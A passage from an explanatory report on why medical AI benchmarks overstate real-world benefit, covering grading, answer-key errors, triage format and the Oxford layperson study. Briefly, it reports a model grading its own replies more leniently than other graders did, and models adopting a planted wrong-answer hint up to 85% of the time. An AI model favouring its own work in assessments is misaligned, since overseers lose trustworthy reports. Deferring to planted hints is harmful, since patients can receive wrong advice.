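The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that someone who describes her symptoms badly is no more likely than anyone else to distrust the advice. Researchers can avoid this assumption by measuring each percentage among the people who got through the previous step, but they may have to take the percentages from separate studies. Of the 100 people, the number who act could range from 15, if no one fails at more than one step, to 60, if the failures overlap as much as possible. The same four percentages could therefore mean anywhere from 3 to 12 harms averted.

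In practice, some people ignore a chatbot and go to hospital because they feel terrible. It is therefore less realistic to assume that people go only if the advice reaches and convinces them. That assumption requires all 30 people who would have gone anyway to be among the 36 who follow the advice.

Suppose instead that the 40 people who don't adopt the chatbot's advice do what they would have done without it, so 30% of them, or 12, go to hospital. The other 60 follow the advice even when it is wrong. Suppose also that the chatbot reassures everyone who leaves out important details. About 36 of the 60 then go to hospital, which brings the total to 48. This averts 9.6 harms, and the gain is 3.6 instead of 1.2.

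Under these assumptions, better accuracy still adds 0.3, but higher adoption adds only 1.2, because more people also adopt wrong advice. Better descriptions add 1.5. So the best improvement depends on what people do when the chatbot's advice is wrong, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

The chatbot can also do harm. Of the 60 people who adopt its advice, 36 (60%) go to hospital. This is an improvement if only 30% would have gone without the chatbot. But if the symptoms are so alarming that 80% would have gone without it, the total number who go falls from 80 to 68, and 2.4 more people come to serious harm. Getting more users to trust the chatbot would then make things worse, although its accuracy is still 95%.

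### Needless visits among the other 900

The remaining 900 users don't need a hospital, but suppose 90 of them would have gone to one if they hadn't used the chatbot. Suppose too that the chatbot is right in 95% of their fully described cases, and that these users describe their cases fully, adopt the advice and carry it out at the same rates as before. The results then depend heavily on whether the chatbot reassures people who leave out important details, as above, or more cautiously tells them all to go to hospital.

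| | No chatbot | Reassuring version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases who go, of 100 | 30 | 48 | 64 |
| Harms averted | 6.0 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Needless visits, of 900 | 90 | 53 | 199 |

Both versions score 95% on a benchmark of fully described cases. Compared with no chatbot, the reassuring version reduces both harms and needless visits. The cautious version averts 3.2 more harms than the reassuring one but causes 146 more needless visits, or 45 for each extra harm averted. Many people would accept that trade if the harm is permanent brain damage, but probably not if it is a few more days of pain. The extra visits also lengthen the wait for everyone else in the emergency department, including people who never used the chatbot.

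### Where the value is lost

Each loss in the invented case belongs to one of the six tiers. The calculation left out the loss from a system that fails to run, but that loss also belongs to one of the tiers.

| Loss | Size in the invented case | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| The system is down or answers inconsistently | Not counted | One, reliable operation |
| The model is wrong about a full description | 5% | Two, answer accuracy |
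| The user leaves out something important | 30% | Three, user judgement |
| The user rejects correct advice | 40% | Three, user judgement |
| The user accepts the advice but doesn't carry it out | 10% | Four, user decision |
| The user would have done the same without the AI | 30 of 100 people | Four, user decision |
| Prompt care makes no difference | 80% | Five, user outcome |
| Needless visits use up time, money and hospital space | Up to 109 more visits than with no chatbot | Six, societal effect |

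The percentages for tier three are the hardest to guess, and only experiments with real conversations can supply them.

Accuracy can overstate benefit for reasons outside the chain. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) notes that benchmarks count wrong answers without measuring how serious the errors are. A model that makes five harmless mistakes in 100 answers gets the same score as one that makes five fatal ones.

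Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examined 28 cases in which AI systems disappointed in use, and found three recurring problems. The benchmark may measure the wrong thing, such as how fluent a legal document is when its citations are false. It may measure how well people perform with the AI's help but miss a loss of skill afterwards. Or a good average may hide poor results for some groups of users. One of their cases is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the developer's tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. They chose cases that illustrate a gap between benchmark results and results in use, so the cases can't show how often accurate systems disappoint.

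One proposal is to measure utility, the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of the AI. The result depends on the point of comparison. A programmer may work faster with an AI than without it today, yet be slower without it than she was a year ago.

### When accuracy understates the benefit

A less accurate system can also do more good. Suppose that among people who have nobody to ask about their symptoms, only 10 of every 100 urgent cases would go to hospital unaided. With the reassuring chatbot and the other percentages unchanged, a model with 80% accuracy would raise this to 34 and avert 4.8 more harms. If 55 of every 100 would go anyway among people with a good telephone nurse, a model with 95% accuracy would raise this to 58 and avert only 0.6 more harms. The less accurate model does eight times as much good because its users had so little help before.

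Two sources of information can also be worth more together than their separate accuracy suggests. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, using different evidence. When only one source is available, a patient it flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. When both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only when the chance is above 50%, neither source has any value alone, but together they identify about half the people with the disease.

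A tool may also save time or money without changing anyone's conclusions. Suppose a doctor takes 10 minutes to write a letter. With an AI draft, 85% of letters take her 3 minutes, and the other 15% take 12 because she has to discard the draft and start again. Her average is 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 12 = 4.35 minutes, so over 20 letters she saves nearly two hours. An error rate of 15% would be alarming if the drafts went straight to patients, but here each bad draft adds only two minutes to her usual time, provided she notices it. *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in heart care, recommends that trials in clinics measure the time saved and the errors that doctors catch, as well as what happens to patients.

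## Tiers one and two: reliable operation and correct answers

The calculation of harms averted used an assumed accuracy of 95% for the chatbot. A measured accuracy depends on which version of the model the testers used, how they asked the questions, who wrote the reference answers and who graded the replies. Changing any of these can change the same model's score by many points.

### Asking the same question again

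Language models produce text piece by piece and usually choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured how much AI answers to health questions vary. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and asked each one three times, in fresh conversations, to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They used both the ChatGPT website and the API, the channel for programmers that most evaluations use. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. Two answers with five items each would have an overlap of 0.67 if they shared four. Repeated answers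 from the same channel had an average overlap of between 0.59 and 0.66. For the recommended level of care, such as self-care or the emergency department, the overlap was about 0.7. Answers that differ don't necessarily contradict each other, since one may only mention an extra test, and Pu and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct.

Switching from the API to the website barely changed the clinical content, but it changed how the models interacted with the user. GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of its answers on the website and 54% through the API, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% on the website and 77% through the API. API results can therefore be too high or too low for website users, and no fixed correction will work for both models. ChatGPT's separate health mode switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a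 parent asking about a child may get a different product from a patient asking about herself.

Models answer more consistently when they only have to pick an option. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), 13 models answered each exam question three times and chose the same option every time on 92.3% to 100% of the questions. But one of the perfectly consistent models got only 89% of the questions right, so it made the same mistakes in every run.

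Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, found much larger differences between models when they had to name a diagnosis. Over three runs at temperature zero, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis 95.1% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the small model MedGemma 1.5 4B. Each agreement figure is close to the cube of the model's accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 flash, for example, was about 83% accurate and had 58% agreement, and 0.83³ is 0.57. This would happen if each run's mistakes fell on cases at random, but models usually get the same hard cases wrong each time. One model in the exam study was 88% accurate but chose the same option every time for 98% of the questions. Xia's agreement figures therefore need checking against the raw data.

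Web search can add to the variation between repeated answers. When Pu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web, repeated answers to the same question shared only about 17% of the pages they cited. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of AI for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), ran 50 scenarios ten times each. With web search, the model's advice on urgency changed between runs in 13 of the 50.

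A model's overall score can also vary from run to run. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests how well models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. On one of its measures, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three runs with identical settings. A five-point lead in a single run could easily be chance, so tier-one evidence should include several runs and the spread between them.

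### Failures, versions and settings

Testers can inflate a score by leaving out unanswered questions. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, times out on 50 and answers 900 correctly. It is right in 94.7% of its answers, but users get a correct answer to only 90% of their questions. McKinney and colleagues recommend measuring failure rates, outages, performance under heavy use and response time, which can vary with the time of day.

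*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports several failures of this kind. OpenAI's content filter rejected every request for GPT-5.5 to mark one set of medical conversations. A daily limit stopped a Google model after 13 of 100 calls, and an xAI safety filter blocked 2 of 200 items. The study involved no patients, but a health service built on the same models could run into the same filters and limits.

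A product name isn't enough to identify what someone tested. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, used a model that OpenAI offers as "chat-latest". OpenAI moves that label to a new model from time to time, so it doesn't identify the one that produced their results. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, recorded the exact model identifier, the settings and the time of every request, because providers update their models without notice. A report should also give the channel used to access the model, any standing instructions, and the tools the model could use.

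### How a benchmark score comes about

The simplest medical benchmarks are exams. MedQA has 1,273 four-option questions from the American medical licensing exam, and a program checks the model's answers against the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the best of 14 models scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts.

Free conversation has no such answer key, so testers need a checklist and someone to apply it. The best-known example is HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries and included 5,000 realistic conversations. The doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation. TechRound puts the total at 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. For example, a checklist might give 10 points for recommending emergency care and 5 for asking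 about medicines, and subtract 5 for suggesting sleep. A reply that recommends emergency care but suggests sleeping first, and doesn't ask about medicines, would get 5 of a possible 15 points, or 0.33.

Another model, GPT-4.1, applies the checklists. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, because doctors often disagree. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a different AI grader on OpenAI's collection of doctors' judgements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the grader scored 0.698, while the doctors scored 0.672 against their colleagues. But when this grader replaced GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, it marked one model 6.4 points lower on the criteria that apply to many conversations and was more lenient on those written for a single conversation. Adding a constant to the scores cannot correct for differences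 in both directions, so scores from different graders are not comparable.

AI graders may also be too generous. Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checked whether four models noticed that something was missing. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies and approved of 52% and 70% of them, while the four AI graders approved of between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, which placed it second-best among the four models. According to the other three graders, the figure was 30%, which placed it third. GPT-5.5 is a lenient grader in general, and with so few conversations, its extra leniency towards itself could be chance. Some of the shortened messages also still contained a question that a model could answer. Even so, a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work.

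On a later version, HealthBench Professional, a model set up for clinicians scored 59.0 and doctors' replies scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, notes that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't show how well the model or the doctors would answer an ordinary day's questions. A checklist also favours long replies that cover everything, which a busy doctor may not write.

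### Leaked questions and faulty keys

Most benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. On average, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. If the reconstructed questions were the only ones the models had memorised, leaving them out would lower the average score by little more than one percentage point. The test is rough because a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options, and it may remember an answer even if it can't reconstruct the question.

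A cleaner method is to use cases that appeared after the model's training ended. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on cases from online medical communities, and 84% did worse on the later cases. Yan and colleagues take this as confirmation that leaked questions are widespread, but the later cases may have been harder or required medical knowledge newer than the models.

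Errors in the answer key can make a model look worse than it is. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the figures needed to calculate the correct answers. In one case GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood measurement. At least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. With a corrected key, leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher. An AI model produced most of the corrections, but doctors worked through 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and the old one in 10.

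Even a new benchmark can have a poor answer key. An emergency physician who reviewed the reference answers in *ClinicalBench* (2026) rated only 44% of them fully correct.

Faulty answer keys don't always change how models rank. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions that all twelve of their main models missed. For 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer, which suggests that the key may be wrong. A newer model flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, and for 60 other questions on which the leading models gave different answers. Leaving out all 125 flagged questions did not change the ranking.

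### What the answer format changes

Multiple-choice questions give a model a list of possible answers, which patients don't. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of the fall is artificial, because they kept questions that make little sense without options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. But the options also narrowed the gap between larger and smaller models from the same company, from 13.4 points to 10.1. The wider gap matters to hospitals that have to run a small model on their own computers to protect patients' data.

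Format can also change a safety finding. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. They had required it to answer with a letter from A to D and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (first posted in March 2026 and later revised), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six leading models in four formats. They counted an answer as correct if its urgency fell within the range accepted in the original study.

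| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, 4 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, structured | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, structured | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Like a patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The rate for emergencies is based on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In every free-text answer that counted as under-triage, the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a reading was high. Two AI graders had to convert this advice into a triage letter and chose C, for care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed two of these replies considered them safe and appropriate. When the models had to choose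 a letter themselves, they mostly chose D, for the emergency department.

The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't separate changes in their advice from changes in how the graders scored it. The direction of the effect also isn't stable. In an earlier experiment with 17 of their own cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models did 6.4 points better with natural messages than with exam-style prompts. They first concluded that natural conversation rescues triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment.

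### What averages hide

Overall accuracy in the triage experiment varied by less than 6 percentage points between formats, while the failure rate for emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. Accuracy also depended on whether the case included measurements such as blood tests. With patient-style messages and free-text answers, the models were right in 84.7% of cases with measurements and 72.6% of those with symptoms alone. The lower figure is more relevant to someone at home without test results.

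A chatbot can do badly for a small group of users without lowering its average accuracy much. If it is right for 92% of 950 users and 52% of the other 50, its overall accuracy is still 90%. McKinney and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to report results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Averaging repeated runs can also hide failures, because someone who asks once may get the worst answer rather than the average one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower.

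### When only the patient's way of speaking changes

Xia's November 2026 study tested whether models give worse diagnoses to patients who don't describe their symptoms in textbook language. Xia took 400 real cases from a hospital in Shanghai and had each rewritten in six styles: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialect and medically knowledgeable. The facts stayed the same, including when the symptoms began and which ones the patient didn't have. Eight models diagnosed every version three times in Chinese and three times in English, for a total of 115,200 calls.

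For each of the five leading models, accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points across the styles. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, was right in 97.5% to 98.2% of the Chinese cases, depending on the style. So these models diagnosed nearly as well from a frightened or unpolished account as from a neutral one, provided it contained the same facts.

Xia counted how many of the standard medical terms for a patient's symptoms appeared in the answers. The share fell from 37.1% for the neutral style to 30.3% for the poorly educated one because the models had mostly repeated the patient's own words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest", in place of the medical term. This cruder measure alone would have suggested that the answers had lost information. Xia's preferred measure of similarity is described as semantic but also compares words, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that the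 content stayed the same.

The result applies to common conditions with typical symptoms and complete records. Patients who are anxious or know little about medicine may leave out important facts, and Xia designed the study to prevent such omissions.

### The preformulation gap

Hua and colleagues argue that most medical benchmarks begin too late, after someone has already worked out which facts matter and put them in order. Doctors ask questions to turn a patient's vague or misleading worry into a usable description. Hua and colleagues call the distance between the two the preformulation gap.

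They demonstrated the problem in August 2026 with four invented patients and three models, which stood in for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In later messages he mentioned thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis. None of the models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines, and all three included advice on home care. After the patient supplied the facts, all three models identified the danger.

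Across the four patients, 9 of 12 first replies offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt", to whom every model responded with warnings and questions. The models seem to have responded more cautiously when the complaint sounded alarming.

Hua and colleagues then told the models to ask a few questions before giving advice. The number of first replies that gave premature advice fell from 9 to 0, but the models didn't always ask the right questions. In separate runs, a simulated patient revealed facts only in reply to a question. The diabetes came up before the script disclosed it in one of three conversations without the instruction, and in none with it.

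The demonstration is too small to show how common the problem is. Each model was tested on each patient only once per condition, the researchers scored the conversations themselves, and the final advice was usually cautious. It does show that a model can interpret a fact correctly and still fail to elicit it, which a benchmark that supplies complete cases cannot detect.

Together, the three experiments suggest that the leading models' medical knowledge is no longer their main weakness for common conditions. When the models have all the facts, they usually reach the right diagnosis, however the patient talks. Problems arise when facts are missing and when a grader has to reduce the advice to a category. Missing facts also make the advice harder to grade. In the triage experiment, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient hadn't said, such as a blood sugar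 reading. If a benchmark stops after one reply, the grader has to score that conditional advice as if it were final, without seeing what the model would do with the reading.

A better test would start with a rough message, answer the model's questions from a script, and grade its final recommendation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in their field. Even then, a scripted test can't show whether a real person would read past the first paragraph of the model's reply.

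### What a tier-two result supports

A sound tier-two result supports the narrow claim that a named version of a model, with stated instructions and settings, matched the reference answers on a certain share of a particular set of questions. It can also show that one model did better than another, if both had the same questions and the same grader, and the gap is larger than chance would produce. The four best models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested had overlapping confidence intervals on every benchmark, so their order means little.

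A bad result can be enough to reject a system if the test's answer key and format are sound. For example, a chatbot that misses emergencies in complete descriptions is unlikely to catch them in vague ones.

A good result does not show that a system is safe or that it can replace a doctor. It can't be assumed to hold for triage if the study tested diagnosis, or for a consumer product with different instructions if the study tested the API. Exam scores also poorly predict how well real users do with a chatbot's help. In the hypothetical case of the 100 urgent patients, even a flawless tier-two study could establish only the 95% accuracy, not the percentages that depend on users.

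## Tier three: what people conclude with the AI's help

A tier-three study tests whether people reach better conclusions with an AI system than without it. The conclusion might be a diagnosis, a reading of an X-ray or an opinion about how soon to see a doctor. An opinion about what to do still belongs to tier three, and tier four begins when someone acts on it.

### Three numbers to compare

A complete study gives the same cases to people who use the model, to people in a control condition, and to the model alone. McKinney and colleagues list such comparisons among the common designs for trials of language models with doctors. Much of the research with members of the public has been less complete. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, note that earlier researchers typically tested people and software separately.

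Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users reach the right conclusion. If 50% of the control group do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and if 60% do, it is zero. The model's score when tested alone helps explain the result. If it scores 62%, users are already getting nearly all the help it can give, and they need a better model. If it scores 95%, users are missing most of what it could tell them, so changing how it asks questions and presents its answers will probably help more than adding to its medical knowledge. Someone who saw only the model's 95% and the control group's 50% would expect an uplift of 45 points rather than 10.

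Using the model alone is sometimes a real option and sometimes only a point of comparison. A hospital could let software read an X-ray without a radiologist. People at home don't have that option, because a chatbot has no information about a headache until somebody describes it.

### The Oxford study

Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, measured all three numbers with members of the public. They ran the experiment between August and October 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The 1,298 volunteers were adults in the UK, recruited online and paid £2.25 each.

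Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a brain bleed. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The cases included irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying at university, so the volunteers had to work out what to mention.

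Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Each volunteer worked through up to two cases, which gave 600 responses per group. For each case, volunteers chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

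When given the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Volunteers using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while volunteers did so about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

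| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to the user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions on its own but the best at mentioning them to users. The figures in the middle column have a margin of error of about six points either way, so this reversal could be due to chance.

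The volunteers did poorly on the two tasks for partly different reasons. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, so the trouble with that task arose in the volunteers' conversations with them. But the models often chose the wrong level of care even when given all the facts, and Llama 3 alone was not reliably better at this than the volunteers who used it. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases with three levels of care. The best was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

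### How the right answers got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when working alone. It mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations with users, and about a third of those users named one in their final answers. The rate therefore fell by roughly 30 points by the time the model replied, and by another 30 by the time users gave their answers.

The missing facts explain much of the drop from 94.7% to 65.7%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the volunteer's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the volunteer never added any more symptoms. Those nine are 30% of the conversations they read closely, the same share used in the worked example of 100 urgent cases. One volunteer with the gallstones case didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

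The two volunteers who got opposite advice about a brain bleed had also given the chatbot different facts. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of a bleed. A doctor would have asked how the headache started. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one finally accepted.

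Some volunteers also steered the model by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, and got narrow replies. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a blunter form of steering on three leading models from 2025. It added a hint to 100 exam questions stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. A patient's hunch is much less forceful than such a hint, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary conversations.

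The models made mistakes too. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the volunteer gave more details. Another chatbot recommended Australia's emergency number.

Once the chatbots had replied, the volunteers had difficulty choosing among the suggested conditions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. The volunteers' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. They would have done nearly as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Because the scoring did not penalize wrong conditions, GPT-4o's users could have reached about 66%, well above the control group, by copying down everything it suggested.

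That would have improved their score without necessarily leaving them better informed. A person who learns that her headache might be a migraine, tension or a brain bleed still has to decide which to take seriously. In interviews by Kopka and colleagues, people tended to let the technology gather and analyze information, but they combined it and made the final decision themselves, which is the step where the Oxford volunteers did badly.

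Laypeople may also struggle to tell a good answer from a mediocre one. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The doctors saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople liked all three models about equally. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 are a small and unrepresentative sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, making a model more thorough could leave its users understanding less.

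User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an AI helps people reach better conclusions. In the Oxford study, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they did worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their ten cases from the MedQA benchmark, and compared each model's score on a condition with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching case. Ten cases and three models gave 30 comparisons. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing care, and it was largely unrelated to how well the users did. In several comparisons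 the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

They then replaced the volunteers with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which was instructed to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the volunteers. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the volunteers' rate, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

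Besides being too optimistic, the simulation was of little use for identifying the cases that real people find difficult. If simulated users of GPT-4o chose the right care 10 percentage points more often in one case than in another, real users did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten of them chose the right care or none did. Real people given the same case varied a lot, because they noticed different things and described them differently.

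With only ten cases per model, these relationships are imprecise, and a better simulator might do better. Still, a developer who relied on either test would have expected the chatbots to help.

### Limits of the study

The volunteers weren't ill and had nothing to lose by a wrong answer, so they may have put in less effort than real patients would. But they could also reread the case while they typed, which a real patient can't do. It is hard to tell which way these differences bias the results.

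The comparison was also demanding for the chatbots, because many people in the control group ended up on the National Health Service website, which is written for the public and describes common conditions. Chatbots might compare better where no such website exists, or for rare diseases that people wouldn't think to look up.

Bean and colleagues replaced 98 volunteers because the models failed to respond in time. Replacing them was reasonable in a study of conversations, but a health service would have to count those cases as failures at tier one.

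The models are now more than two years old, and much better ones have replaced them. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the complete cases, so greater medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points on that task. A newer model would have to help mainly by asking for missing facts and by making its conclusion hard to overlook.

### Has the gap narrowed?

It may have, but there is little evidence from real users. A member of the Oxford team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models in triage suggest the same problems remain. The article doesn't name the studies, and the newer triage experiments in the previous section tested models without human users.

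A much larger trial has finished in China, but its registry entry gives no results. The entry, for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 adults, who each read one of 48 short cases and wrote down a first guess. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer again using either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine. They also gave the same cases to four models alone and to 33 experienced doctors, so the trial can supply all three numbers and a comparison with professionals.

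The researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, but the cut-off was three minutes for the search group and six for the DeepSeek group. Someone who took four minutes would therefore count only in the search group. If hasty people do worse, this rule could make DeepSeek look better than it is, so readers should check this detail when the results appear.

A smaller trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is testing a remedy. It began recruiting 220 people in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027. Both groups may use GPT-4o along with their usual sources. In one group, GPT-4o has instructions to ask about the symptoms before it suggests anything, and then to list the possible conditions with their likelihoods and a recommended level of care. The questions are meant to draw out details that users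 leave out, and the fixed layout is meant to make the advice harder to overlook. Both groups use the same model, so any difference must come from how it conducts the conversation.

Neither trial uses a model from 2026, however, so they can't settle how well people do with the current ones.

### Doctors using AI

Early experiments with doctors were discouraging, even though doctors should lose less of the AI's accuracy than laypeople do, because they know which facts matter and can judge an answer. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

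Bean and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence, which is the double counting described earlier.

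More recent results are better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, reported that students with a language model got 77.5% of leading diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Each group had only 34 students, but the difference is far too big to be luck. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis and none of the others did.

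These students had much more to gain from a model than the Oxford volunteers did. The Oxford control group could look up common conditions on a good website, while the students without a model faced diseases that few of them would have seen. Experienced rheumatologists would recognise more of the cases unaided, so a model would presumably help them less.

Some of the newer studies have weaker designs. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), seven junior physicians assessed cases before and after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions. Their scores rose, with a p-value of 0.016. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the suggestions made no difference. With seven people, the lowest p-value the test can give is 2 ÷ 2⁷, or 0.016, so all seven must have improved. But they were also assessing the cases for a second time, and no comparison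 group reassessed them without DeepSeek.

A larger experiment used the same before-and-after design, and its published results are detailed enough to address that objection. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a program called CORA, which looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

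The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, all in cases where CORA had given the right answer. A second look by itself therefore seems not to have helped.

All of these experiments used written cases, exam-style questions or stored images. The Kenyan clinic studies in the next section involved real patients.

### Measuring reliance

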